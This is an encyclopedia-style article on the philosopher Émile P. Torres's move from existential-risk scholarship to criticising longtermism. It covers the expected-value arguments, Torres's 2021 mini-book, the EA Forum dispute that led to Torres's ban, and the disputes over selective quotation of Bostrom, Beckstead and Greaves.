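# Émile P. Torres: from existential-risk scholar to critic of longtermism

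## What Torres defended, and how the break came about

Émile P. Torres is an American philosopher and intellectual historian who writes about the science, history and ethics of human extinction. Torres uses they/them pronouns and published as Phil Torres until about 2022. For roughly a decade they belonged to the community of scholars who study threats to humanity's survival, and in 2016 and 2017 they published two books introducing the field to general readers and students. Torres then became one of the best-known critics of longtermism, a moral outlook common among those scholars. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, cites a 2023 survey that ranks them sixth among contributors to the literature on existential risk.

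### Existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. He defined it as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His later definition referred to the premature extinction of that life, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. Both definitions include outcomes other than extinction, so a permanent global tyranny could qualify even if everyone survived it.

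Much then depends on what "potential" covers, and people disagree about that. Torres told Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that writers of the later twentieth century had already counted the lost future among the harms of extinction but put more emphasis on the deaths of living people. Bostrom's concept reversed the emphasis. Torres now describes an existential risk as any event that would prevent "a cosmic posthuman utopia". Bostrom's definitions do not contain that phrase, but his 2002 paper did class some outcomes as existential because humanity would never reach a posthuman stage, which gives Torres's description some support.

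Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its usual starting point is a 1972 article by Peter Singer. Most people would ruin a good suit to pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries ought to give up similar luxuries for children dying far away. Effective altruists also asked which charities do the most good with the money, and they often settled on antimalarial bednets. In *An odd and peculiar ideology*, an interview with Menhard, Torres dates the first EA organisation, Giving What We Can, which worked on global poverty, to 2009.

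Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better should be one of our main moral aims today. According to Torres, it grew out of EA in the early 2010s, when some members read a 2003 paper in which Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled space. If the aim is to help as many people as possible, and nearly all the people who will ever live are still to come, it seems best to focus on the far future. The Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the most careful version of this argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, where they defend the stronger view that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today.

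They reason in terms of expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. Take a deliberately cautious guess about the future. Humanity never leaves Earth, lasts about a million years (10⁴ centuries), and 10¹⁰ people live in each century. That makes 10¹⁴ future lives. Now suppose that some project lowers the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸. Then:

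10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶

The project is worth as much, in expectation, as saving a million lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that saving one life with bednets costs around $4,000, so saving a million would cost about $4 billion. If the project costs less than that, it saves more lives per dollar, in expectation, than bednets do.

Whether anyone can achieve such a reduction at that price is a separate question, and here the case rests on either a very large future or a judgment about AI. A hundred dollars spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives. On the cautious guess of 10¹⁴ future lives, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the same hundred dollars would yield 0.00003 lives if spent on finding the remaining large asteroids, 0.02 if spent on preventing pandemics, and 100 if spent on the safety of artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every field). Only the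 last beats bednets, and they admit that no hard quantitative evidence guides that estimate. All three options beat bednets easily on their main figure of 10²⁴ future lives, but that figure requires giving some credence to space settlement or digital minds.

It also assumes total utilitarianism, the moral view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing, so that adding happy people makes the world better. The calculation therefore counts a happy life that never begins as a loss, on the same scale as a life cut short. Greaves and MacAskill adopt this view for the calculation, then argue that their conclusion also holds on several rival views. They are less sure that it holds without their assumption about how to treat very small probabilities.

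### Torres's work inside the field

Torres came to these ideas from religion. They grew up in a fundamentalist evangelical family with constant talk of the Rapture, and they told INDY Week, for its March 2016 review of *The End*, that they remembered fearing Bill Clinton was the Antichrist. They began to lose their faith at 19 or 20. This left a "religion shaped hole", they said in a 2023 interview with the Truthout podcaster Kelly Hayes, and they eventually filled it with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits.

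Torres discovered transhumanism around 2005 through Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, and at first reacted with "horror". Even the people promoting the new technologies conceded that these might kill everyone. Torres thought it safer never to build them, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in *Wired* in 2000, and the second paper Torres published was a critique of transhumanism. Torres changed their mind because they believed nobody could stop the technology. If it was coming anyway, they told Sirius, the best course was to join the transhumanists and steer it. Torres was an enthusiast for about six years. They worked as a research assistant to Kurzweil and wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technology and existential risk, according to the biography in *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Danaylov, 2023).

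Torres's first book came out in February 2016. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where Torres was an affiliate scholar, announced it in *Phil Torres publishes book on Existential Risks* (2016), which presented it as the first non-academic book to cover all the most pressing existential risks. According to Mountain Beltway's *The End, by Phil Torres* (2019), written by a geology teacher who had invited Torres to his class, half of the book covers secular dangers and half covers religious visions of the end.

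Scholars of existential risk and preachers of the apocalypse issue similar warnings, Torres told INDY Week, but the scholars ground theirs in science and evidence. One example was designer pathogens. In nature, a microbe that kills too quickly fails to reach its next host, which limits how lethal microbes become, but an engineer could combine the lethality of rabies with the contagiousness of a cold.

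The religious half also has a practical purpose, which is to show how belief could give people a motive to use technology destructively. According to Foreword Reviews' review of *The End* (2016), Torres paid particular attention to Christian, Muslim and Jewish groups that try to bring about the apocalypse, among them the Islamic State and al-Qaeda. In the publisher's description, the book's thesis is that belief in religious end-time stories "is inching us ever closer to a secular apocalypse" and that humanity must choose reason over faith.

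Torres also accepted a version of the reasoning behind the expected-value calculation. In the 2016 interview, they said that even a very small probability could amount to a significant risk "if the consequences are massive". They also said that if humanity overcame these dangers, it would not be "crazy" to expect a world that would look utopian to us today.

The second book, *Morality, foresight, and human flourishing* (2017), is a textbook with a foreword by the astronomer Martin Rees. It surveys risks from asteroid impacts to machine superintelligence, considers strategies for reducing them, and argues that avoiding an existential catastrophe should be among our highest moral priorities. This comes close to longtermism but is weaker than what Greaves and MacAskill later defended, because it allows for other priorities and someone could hold it purely for the sake of people now alive.

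Its most original part concerns what Torres calls agential risk. Much of the earlier literature went through dangerous technologies one at a time. Torres asked who would use them, and why. An advanced technology can harm humanity, but normally only if someone uses it, and Torres called the combination of user and device an "agent-tool coupling". The agent may act from malice or by mistake. In *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, a review in the journal *Futures*, Umbrello (2018) reports Torres's view that agents matter at least as much to the study of risk as weapons do. A government could therefore reduce the danger by restricting the tool or by attending to the people who might want it. The framework also explains why a textbook on extinction discusses eschatology, the study of beliefs about the end of the world. Torres urged scholars of risk to learn about these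 beliefs because they have influenced history.

Umbrello recommended the book warmly and called the material on agential risk "a welcome and novel inclusion". He worked at the same institute that had listed Torres as an affiliate scholar, so his praise is better evidence of how insiders received the book than of how a sceptic would have. His one substantive complaint was that Torres did not distinguish the transhumanist sense of "posthuman" from a nearly opposite one in critical theory, though he said Torres used the transhumanist sense throughout.

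Torres defended the field against outsiders too. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, devoted a chapter of *Enlightenment Now* (2018) to existential threats and argued that much of the alarm about them was overblown and could itself do harm. Torres soon answered with a public rebuttal, a year before the date they now give for leaving.

### The break

Torres says they were an active member, from 2009 to 2019, of the wider movement they now call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, longtermism and five related ideologies. Before leaving, they disagreed with colleagues about climate change. Torres told Sirius that they used to argue it was a much bigger problem than the field supposed, while their colleagues expected a future AI to work out what to do about it.

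Torres also fell out with the Future of Life Institute, though it is less clear when. Torres had written for the institute before 2017. By Torres's own account, which *Politico* reported in November 2022, the institute dropped them and took their articles off its website after they turned against its optimism about technology and argued for measures such as a moratorium on developing AI. In 2023 the institute itself published an open letter calling for a pause in the development of new AI models, as Menhard notes. If a moratorium really was the main disagreement, the institute later moved some way towards Torres's position.

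Torres was a visitor at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) for part of 2019, for several months according to Danaylov. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Torres recalls a colleague there telling them that "Effective Altruism is the devil". Torres says they strongly disagreed at the time but were "basically on board" within a few months. They published this recollection seven years after the event and do not name the colleague, but it fits the date they give elsewhere for the break.

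Torres gave Hayes two reasons for the change, though critics have since questioned Torres's motives. The first, which Torres called "very embarrassing", was that they had started to read scholars who were not white men. Over several years they came across Indigenous, Muslim, feminist, Afrofuturist and disability-rights ideas about what the future should be like, and noticed that the literature they had been contributing to made almost no reference to them. They came to see the utopia they had been working towards as "deeply impoverished", and now think most of humanity would refuse it if it were described in detail.

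The second reason came from the history of utopian movements that turned violent. Torres found that many of them had at their core a vision of paradise and a broadly utilitarian belief that the ends can justify the means, and saw both in longtermism. A believer who expects astronomical numbers of happy people in the future might justify almost anything to bring that future about.

This second argument resembles *The End*, the 2016 book in which the dangerous believers were religious and science was the remedy. In the later version, the people who hold the end-time belief are secular, and some are Torres's former colleagues. The argument is worth considering as a claim about risk, because Torres had told the field to study agents and their motives. But it cannot show that longtermism is false, because Greaves and MacAskill could be right about the value of the future even if some of their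 readers drew murderous conclusions.

The objections to the doctrine itself come from what Torres told Robinson (2023) in *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies*. One is that total utilitarians treat people as containers of value. They want more containers as well as full ones, so they regard the non-birth of future people as a catastrophe. Torres finds this "very implausible", and anyone who agrees will reject the step in the calculation that turns 10¹⁴ possible people into a million lives saved.

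The other objection is that we are clueless about the world in a thousand or a billion years and should therefore work on problems we understand, such as poverty. This seems the weaker of the two. Greaves and MacAskill chose extinction as their main example because it is permanent, so we can predict that an extinct species will still be extinct in a million years without knowing what else the world will be like. They do have to assume that the lives extinction would prevent are good on average, so the objection still has some force. Torres made both points four years after the break, so it is hard to know how much they contributed to it.

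Torres's change of view appeared in print in 2021, when they self-published a mini-book against longtermism and wrote essays for *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*. Torres told Hayes that their worry about violence was "merely hypothetical" when they first wrote about it: they were warning about where the ideology could lead a true believer, not claiming that any longtermist had called for violence.

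## The 2021 mini-book and the reply from Cambridge

Torres put the mini-book online in early 2021 and announced it in *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?* (2021), a post on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists. The title comes from the 2002 paper in which Bostrom described even the worst disasters of the past as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Torres argued that longtermism could have disastrous consequences if powerful politicians or lone actors took it seriously, because it had "all the ideological ingredients needed to justify a genocidal catastrophe".

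### The argument

Torres began by arguing that longtermists rely on total utilitarianism, which most moral philosophers do not accept, and that they inflate the value of the future by counting enormous numbers of people simulated on computers. Torres also argued that longtermists build transhumanism and space settlement into the idea of existential risk, because Bostrom counts any future in which humanity never reaches "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe.

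Torres had illustrated this last point a year earlier by imagining a future in which medicine cures Alzheimer's and heart disease, people live to 95, and the population settles at eight billion. Technology then stops advancing for good, and life goes on in the same way for a billion years. Trillions of people would live well, but as Torres reads Bostrom's definition, this would be a catastrophe of the same kind as extinction.

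Torres also argued that if almost any sacrifice is acceptable to protect such a future, a government with these commitments could justify watching everyone all the time or killing a great many people.

Some readers could not tell whether Torres's target was longtermism, Bostrom or utilitarianism in general. Torres had called the movement millennialist, meaning that its members expect a world full of suffering to give way soon to a perfect one. A commenter, Alex HT, replied that longtermists need not believe any of this. Torres answered that the target was "Bostromism", the system of moral claims in Bostrom's work, and that transhumanists plainly regard the present world as something to escape. Torres added that Bostromism had hugely influenced the leading longtermists of the day.

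That answer made the target clearer, but it also let longtermists concede the case against Bostrom and say that they believed something else. Another reader thought this would be too easy, because a movement cannot protect a belief from criticism by leaving it out of the official definition if most of its members hold it.

### Destroying Germany

The example of mass killing came from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk. His 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* imagines the head of the CIA telling the US president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Häggström wrote that a president who had taken Bostrom's reasoning to heart might do the arithmetic and decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

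The arithmetic works even with the cautious guess of 10¹⁴ future lives:

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁸

The attack would save 100 million lives in expectation, which is more than Germany's population of a little over 80 million. That figure depends on counting people who do not yet exist. If the president counted only the eight billion or so people now alive, the same calculation would give 8,000 lives, and the attack would be absurd.

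Häggström meant this as a warning. He could find no flaw in Bostrom's reasoning while the discussion stayed abstract, but he was "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking it literally. He also argued, on the president's own terms, that destroying Germany would raise the risk of a global nuclear war by more than one in a million. He was not confident that world leaders would understand this, and he ended by accepting an absolute limit on what anyone may do, however much future value is at stake.

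Torres used the case to argue that longtermism is dangerous. Alex HT took the complaint to be that a longtermist would consider the attack. That objection seems weak, since anyone who compares options considers some terrible ones. Another reader, Tyle, thought Torres was worried that a longtermist might choose the attack. Tyle's reading is better, and the sum above gives it some support.

According to Avital Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Häggström "resents" the cherry-picking of his example in Torres's later essay for *Aeon*, because it made him seem to reject longtermism, which he supports. This account is second-hand, and Balwit, as Torres points out in *A Harmful Idea*, worked at Bostrom's institute. Balwit also quotes Torres's remark in the essay that Häggström "perplexingly" tends to speak favourably of longtermism. So Torres may have given the example too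 much weight, but did not hide Häggström's view.

### Belfield's reply

Haydn Belfield, who worked at CSER, found the mini-book on a course syllabus and answered it on 8 March 2021. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, he called the mini-book "insightful and thought-provoking, as well as polemical" and agreed that many of its criticisms of Bostrom "strike true". But he argued that they missed newer versions of longtermism, above all the one in *The Precipice* (2020) by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord.

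Belfield said that total utilitarianism strongly supports longtermism but that longtermists do not need it. Ord also appeals to conservatism, the virtues and our obligations to past generations. This shows that people with many moral views have reason to prevent extinction. It is less clear that these views tell us how much to sacrifice to prevent it. A duty to our ancestors might forbid us to let humanity die out without implying that a tiny reduction in the risk matters more than helping a child with malaria.

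Belfield agreed that the view about simulated people was unusual but thought the argument worked without them. Even if humanity stayed on Earth and lasted only as long as a typical mammal species, there would still be trillions of people to come, which is enough to make the future very important. But on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure, only spending on AI safety does more good than spending the same amount on bednets.

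Belfield's answer on transhumanism relied on the "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would first make itself safe and then decide what to do with its potential. Supporters of the idea would put off radical enhancement and large-scale space settlement until that period was over. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential. Belfield said longtermists would not necessarily see a catastrophe if people chose, after the Long Reflection, to remain human and never leave Earth.

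The word "necessarily" matters because Ord also warns against "forever preserving humanity as it is now", a phrase Balwit quotes. She thinks he objects only to a choice that later generations could not reverse. On her reading, Belfield is right about a society that keeps choosing to stay human, but a permanent ban on enhancement might still count as a loss of potential. Balwit also admits that the Long Reflection is an ideal and may never happen, in which case people will make these choices without it.

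Torres had called it "nuts" to keep developing technology as a protection against natural disasters, given that longtermists think technology is by far the greater danger. Belfield replied that longtermists more often recommend differential technological development, speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. The idea is less of a break with Bostrom than Belfield's framing suggests, because Bostrom had written a prominent essay on it. This strategy also assumes that nobody can stop technology altogether, which Belfield accepted but thought people could reasonably question. Torres had once become a transhumanist because of the same assumption but had dropped it by 2021. One reader of the mini-book tentatively read its eighth chapter as recommending a return to pre-industrial technology.

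The charge about surveillance concerned Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a paper on whether civilisation could survive if some future invention let almost anyone cause mass destruction. Bostrom considered extensive surveillance as a possible defence. Belfield thought Bostrom had the wrong threat in mind. He argued that the dangers so far have come mostly from armies and large companies, so longtermists should watch those, and that the benefit of watching everyone else was too small to justify the harms. Torres's own earlier work on agential risk had taken small apocalyptic groups more seriously than Belfield did here. Belfield's answer is reasonable, but if individuals did become able to kill millions, the same reasoning could favour surveillance.

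On mass killing, Belfield said that philosophers have long made this objection to every form of consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act determine whether it is right. He added that consequentialists have standard replies, that some rival theories also permit terrible acts in extreme cases, and that the charge is an odd one against people who care so much about peace and disarmament. These points are true, but the German example suggests that longtermism makes the old problem worse. Ordinary consequentialists would consider killing 80 million people only to prevent a large and fairly likely disaster. Someone who counts 10¹⁴ future lives would consider it for a one-in-a-million chance of losing them. A longtermist can avoid this by accepting a strict limit on harming people, as Häggström did, and Belfield's version of longtermism is compatible with such a limit.

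### The objection about tiny probabilities

Torres also denied that lowering a risk from 0.001% to 0.0001% is morally equivalent to saving thousands of people. Belfield replied that the real numbers are probably much larger. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, and Belfield thought the right policies, such as strong arms control, might reduce it by 1 to 10%.

The commenter jtm, who had put the mini-book on the syllabus, liked much of the reply but thought Belfield had conflated the total risk, the effect of a major policy, and the effect of a donation, which is what a donor needs to know. According to jtm, nobody can buy an arms control regime for $50 million, but the money might make one 1 to 5% more likely.

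Suppose these figures are right, and that Belfield meant 1 to 10 percentage points. Then $50 million lowers the risk by between 0.01 and 0.5 of a percentage point. A donation of $4,000, roughly enough to save one life with bednets, is 1/12,500 of that sum. If the effect is proportional to the money, the donation lowers the risk by an amount between these two:

0.0001 ÷ 12,500 = 8 × 10⁻⁹

0.005 ÷ 12,500 = 4 × 10⁻⁷

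The reduction in Torres's example was 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is larger than either. So jtm was right that Belfield's figures still involve tiny probabilities.

Counting the people alive today makes the comparison easier to accept. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by 8 × 10⁻⁹ saves 64 of them in expectation. A donor who cared nothing about future generations would still choose this over saving one person with bednets, and it is not strange to act on a small chance of preventing a very large number of deaths.

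But neither Belfield nor jtm gave evidence that $50 million could achieve so much, and Greaves and MacAskill's estimates are far lower. Even their figure for AI safety, the most favourable of the three, implies that $4,000 lowers the risk by only 4 × 10⁻¹¹. That is an expected saving of about 0.3 lives among people now alive, so bednets save more unless the donor also counts people who do not yet exist. On these numbers, donors still face the trade-off Torres described. jtm thought accepting this trade-off might still be a reasonable ethical position, but that longtermists who focus on existential risk should admit it is "part of the deal".

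### The dispute about conduct

Much of the discussion under Belfield's post was about Torres rather than the mini-book. John Halstead, a researcher whose work on climate change Torres had criticised, objected to Belfield's courtesy. He said that Torres accused longtermists of white supremacy because of "personal vendettas", and that Torres's arguments were insincere. He also said that Torres had turned on him because he had once criticised Torres.

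Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then co-director of CSER, said his own experience supported this. He said Torres had begun to comment on his "whiteness" and hint at hidden reasons for his views only after he publicly objected to how Torres described other scholars. He apologised for any part CSER had played in legitimising such attacks.

Yet Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed with one of Torres's main concerns. The study of existential risk had started in elite British universities and in places such as the San Francisco Bay Area, and he thought it would miss important values if people from that background kept leading it. He wanted critics inside and outside the field to press the point. But he complained that Torres's hostility "salts the earth" for anyone trying to persuade people who disagreed. Torres had ended the mini-book by saying they hoped to help "rehabilitate" longtermism, and he thought they were doing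 the opposite.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also accused Torres of a double standard. In a 2015 article, Torres had cited a forecast of 2.76 billion Muslims by 2050 and warned that if even 1% of them held "active apocalyptic" views, humanity could face an unprecedented catastrophe. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the figure nonsense and the article fear-mongering, though he credited Torres with writing about Islam with more nuance since. It was fair to ask whether Torres would survive the scrutiny they applied to others, but the answer doesn't affect whether the mini-book was right.

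Torres responded angrily. Ó hÉigeartaigh had written that Torres, who had only visited CSER, had misrepresented themselves as working there, and that it was unclear whether this was deliberate. Torres said they had merely been slow to update their Facebook page. When Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed to a LinkedIn profile with the same mistake, Torres said they had forgotten it existed. They accused him of lying several times and asked how he could still have a job.

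The philosopher Michael Plant took no side on Torres's motives, but thought it could make sense to engage with someone's arguments "whatever their motivation", at least if other people take them seriously. This seems right for most of the mini-book, because anyone can check a sum or a definition without knowing why Torres raised it. Motives matter more where readers have to trust Torres to have chosen quotations fairly. Even there, the evidence of a grudge was mainly the timing of Torres's attacks, as described by two of the targets, and someone who sincerely thought a field was dangerous might also turn on the colleagues who defended it.

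On 12 May 2021 the Forum's lead moderator, Aaron Gertler, announced that Torres could not post there for a year. He cited a "pattern of antagonistic behavior", including swearing, calling Ó hÉigeartaigh a jerk and repeatedly accusing him of lying. The moderators reviewed material from both Torres and Ó hÉigeartaigh and found the disputed statements "open to interpretation but clearly not deliberate lies". Torres had appeared on both websites as working at CSER after leaving, which the moderators considered an easy mistake.

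Gertler said the ban was unrelated to Torres's academic work and that other people could still post and defend that work. He also gave Halstead a warning for making accusations without evidence, but noted that Halstead had later shown him satisfactory evidence in private. Ó hÉigeartaigh objected that he had done the same thing as Halstead and received no warning. Gertler then apologised and said "warning" had been the wrong word.

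### Whether critics paid a price

The moderators punished Torres for rudeness but left the mini-book and the discussion of it in place. Torres's more serious claim was that three collaborators had come under pressure elsewhere to withdraw from joint work. Torres had also said publicly that they had "no doubt" CSER would fire employees who disagreed with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

Ó hÉigeartaigh said that he had not banned anyone from working with Torres, and that a ban would violate academic freedom. He had, however, told colleagues who were still collaborating with Torres about his concerns and left the choice to them. A junior researcher might well feel pressure when a co-director raises such concerns, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's statement and Torres's claim could both be true. Halstead was publicly asking why CSER's staff still worked with Torres at all, but some of them continued to do so. After the ban,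 commenters noted that Simon Beard of CSER was writing the foreword to Torres's next book and that his colleague Luke Kemp had endorsed it.

Kemp also wrote *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field published with Carla Zoe Cremer at the end of 2021. A sympathetic reader on the EA Forum called the pair's bad experience in writing it "worrisome" and said it made them more sceptical of the community's apparent consensus. That experience may support Torres, though accounts conflict about what part Torres played in the paper. If colleagues believed that Torres was involved, some of the resistance may have come from distrust of Torres rather than from unwillingness to hear criticism.

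## The magazine essays and the dispute over quotations

In 2021 Torres took the criticism to a much wider public in two magazine essays. *Current Affairs* published the first, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, in July, and *Aeon* published a more comprehensive one in October. In both, Torres argued that longtermists put fulfilling humanity's "potential" above everything else, and that this gives rich and powerful people a reason to discount the suffering of people alive now.

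### The two essays

Torres began the first essay with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and CSER. Tallinn had said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk without "a runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself uncontrollably. Torres thought longtermism explained the remark. Bostrom had calculated that 10²³ biological humans could live in our supercluster of galaxies. One ten-trillionth of them is ten billion people, so a project that helped only that share would help ten times as many people as one that lifted a billion out of extreme poverty. Anyone who reasons like this will give most climate change a low priority, because so much of its harm falls within the next few centuries.

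As in the mini-book, Torres argued in *Aeon* that longtermists build transhumanism, space settlement and something close to total utilitarianism into the idea of "potential", and that their support for advanced technology is self-defeating.

Peter Singer, whose argument for helping distant strangers helped start effective altruism, agreed with part of this. Citing Torres, he wrote that a longtermist perspective can shrink current problems "to almost nothing" while offering a rationale for doing almost anything to survive.

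The evidence about powerful people was weaker. Torres quoted Elon Musk, who worried more about accelerating emissions than about current ones, and Peter Thiel, who said in 2014 that people thought too much about climate change and too little about AI. Both remarks fit Torres's thesis, but a billionaire could hold these opinions without being influenced by longtermism. Tallinn is a better example because he had given large sums to FHI, though he had denied only that climate change belonged in a particular category.

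### Balwit's reply

Avital Balwit replied on the EA Forum that Torres had misdescribed longtermism, partly by quoting selectively. She also complained that Torres judged sentences from academic philosophy as if they were policy advice.

Torres replied on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people interested in rationality and AI, by copying out her text and adding comments between paragraphs. They stopped about halfway through and promised to cover the rest the following week, so the post contains no reply to her later sections, including the one on limits to harming people.

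Torres's main defence was that they were criticising a view, not the character of the people who held it. They added that scholars of existential risk try to change the world as well as describe it, and have influenced people as powerful as Musk. That is a good reason to ask what would happen if someone acted on these papers. It also makes accurate quotation more important, since few magazine readers will look up the originals.

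### Two remarks by Bostrom

In the *Current Affairs* essay, Torres wrote that within Bostrom's framework "priority number one, two, three, and four" should be to reduce existential risk. The quotation comes from a sentence in Bostrom's 2003 paper that begins "For standard utilitarians". Balwit objected that Bostrom was working out what follows from one moral theory and is not even a consequentialist himself. Torres replied that Bostrom's personal beliefs hardly mattered, because utilitarianism was an integral part of the view he had set out.

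Balwit's objection holds. Later in the same paper, Bostrom considers utilitarians who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from space settlement, these utilitarians would count the loss from extinction as about 40 years from each of six billion lives, or 240 billion years of life. Bostrom thought this comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, which would make existential risk "a very important but not completely dominating concern". Torres's essay gives no indication that Bostrom wrote this.

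The omission is less misleading about Bostrom's work as a whole. He argued in 2003 that many people who are not utilitarians should also regard the loss of future lives as enormous, and he later warned, speaking for himself, against wasting altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". *Beyond Existential Risk*, a later paper on strong longtermism, keeps the reference to utilitarians and still treats a sole focus on existential risk as the view Bostrom suggests. Torres could have quoted the sentence in full and made much the same criticism.

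The other remark concerns disasters that humanity survives. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that the collapse of global civilisation would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", because the survivors could recover. Torres quoted this in a discussion of climate change as evidence that such suffering counts for little with Bostrom. Balwit pointed to the next sentence, where Bostrom says that perhaps we should view both collapse and existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres answered that this phrase "does virtually zero work" in Bostrom's thought, whereas the idea of existential risk matters a great deal to it.

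This objection is also valid, because the missing sentence is about the attitude Torres was attributing to Bostrom. Torres's answer has some force, since "perhaps" is a weak word and someone who finds both outcomes unimaginably bad must still decide which to spend money on preventing. But Torres could have quoted the sentence and then argued that Bostrom's other work outweighed it.

Torres also shortened a passage on global warming from the same paper. They quoted Bostrom's claim that other influences on economic growth will "completely" swamp the economic effects of warming, but left out his remark, shortly before, that the forecasts "might well justify a range of mitigation policies". They also used an ellipsis in place of his condition that climate models do not change radically.

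Bostrom cited an 860% rise in income per person over the twentieth century, which made it 9.6 times as large, and an official British review's estimate that unchecked warming could reduce welfare by as much as a 20% cut in consumption would. If growth in the next century matched the last, people would still end up 7.7 times as rich on average, even with that loss. The argument's weakness is its use of an average, because the people who lose most from warming may not be the ones who gain from growth. Torres mentioned the 18 million people whom rising seas and other changes may displace in Bangladesh by 2050, a reply that works just as well against the full passage.

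### Rich countries and poor countries

The most bitter argument was about Beckstead's (2013) doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, which argued that what matters most is the path our descendants take over millions, billions and trillions of years. In the passage Torres quoted, Beckstead applied this to saving lives today. He reasoned that people in rich countries innovate more and are more productive, so saving them may have larger knock-on effects. He wrote that saving lives in rich and poor countries is about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards, but that it now seemed more plausible to him that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important", other things being equal.

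Balwit called this a "particularly egregious" case of selective quotation, because Torres had used three sentences from a 198-page thesis. She said Beckstead gives all lives the same intrinsic value and was asking only about their effects on others. She added that other things are not equal, because donations go further in poor countries. Beckstead had himself given thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while earning about $20,000 a year as a graduate student. The biography in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013) supports her account of his commitments, since he had been director of research at Giving What We Can and had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell.

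The complaint about quotation mostly fails, because *Current Affairs* printed both the sentence about ordinary standards and the words "other things being equal". Balwit would have had a stronger case against Torres's introduction to the passage, which said that Beckstead thinks "we should actually care more about people in rich countries". That sounds like a claim about whose life is worth more, though Torres later told Balwit that they had not accused Beckstead of ranking the intrinsic value of lives. Beckstead explains near the start of the dissertation that by "important" he means only good or bad consequences for the world, and that he is leaving other moral considerations aside.

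The words "other things being equal" make a large practical difference. Suppose saving a life costs $4,000 in a poor country and $1 million in a rich one. A donor who accepted Beckstead's reasoning would choose the rich country only if saving a life there was more than 250 times as important.

Torres thought this missed the point. If a theory implies that we should kill babies, they wrote, it has gone seriously wrong, even if in practice there is always some reason not to. This is a disagreement about ethics, and Torres has a point, because Beckstead's argument would favour the rich if the facts about costs and effects were different. But most people accept such reasoning in some cases. In an epidemic, many would treat a doctor first because she could then treat others. Few would apply the same rule to whole countries, and anyone who accepts it in the hospital has to explain where it stops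 applying.

Torres then wrote that Beckstead was not the only longtermist to have "explicitly endorsed this view", and quoted Hilary Greaves. She had told Pummer in *Hilary Greaves talks longtermism* (2020) that there was a clear place for moving resources from the affluent West to the global poor, but that "longtermist thought suggests that something else may be better still".

This is the plainest misuse among the disputed quotations, because even the words Torres printed do not support the claim. Greaves does not say that the "something else" is saving people in rich countries. The interview also covered extinction and artificial superintelligence, and the projects that she and MacAskill compared with bednets were all ways of preventing global catastrophes. In another interview she said she felt awful walking past homeless people, but thought it right to support longtermist causes instead.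 Belfield had already answered a similar charge in the mini-book by saying that longtermists have no commitment to giving money to rich people, let alone to taking it from poor countries.

### The charge of white supremacy

Torres drew a further conclusion from Beckstead's passage, writing in *Current Affairs* that critics might suggest that longtermism "supports what Frances Lee Ansley calls white supremacy". Ansley, an American legal scholar, uses the term for a political, economic and cultural system in which white people overwhelmingly control power and material resources. A person can help maintain such a system without holding racist beliefs. In ordinary speech, though, a white supremacist is someone who thinks white people are superior, and many readers took the charge that way. A commenter on LessWrong expected the two sides to use different meanings of the term, with one protesting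 that it was not the Ku Klux Klan and the other replying that it had only meant a system of injustice.

Torres's argument uses "white supremacy" in Ansley's sense. White people make up a larger share of the population in rich countries than in poor ones, so a policy of saving lives in rich countries first would strengthen an existing imbalance, whatever the motive. Torres said they had reached this conclusion by showing the chapter to a professor who works on white supremacy. But the argument depends on somebody adopting the policy. Torres did not name any longtermist who had taken money from poor patients to save rich ones, and Beckstead's own donations had gone to help the poor.

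Some effective altruists disliked the passage too. The Forum commenter jtm posted it in full for context and thought it objectionable as written. Another contributor defended longtermism by pointing out that extinction would kill billions of non-white people and prevent the birth of many more. Someone replied that the charge of racism was overstated, but that how humanity survives also matters. If a small, very rich and almost entirely white group survived a disaster in bunkers, the species would continue, but that would not help anyone else. This criticism resembles Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry about who leads the field, and it is more useful than the dispute over a label.

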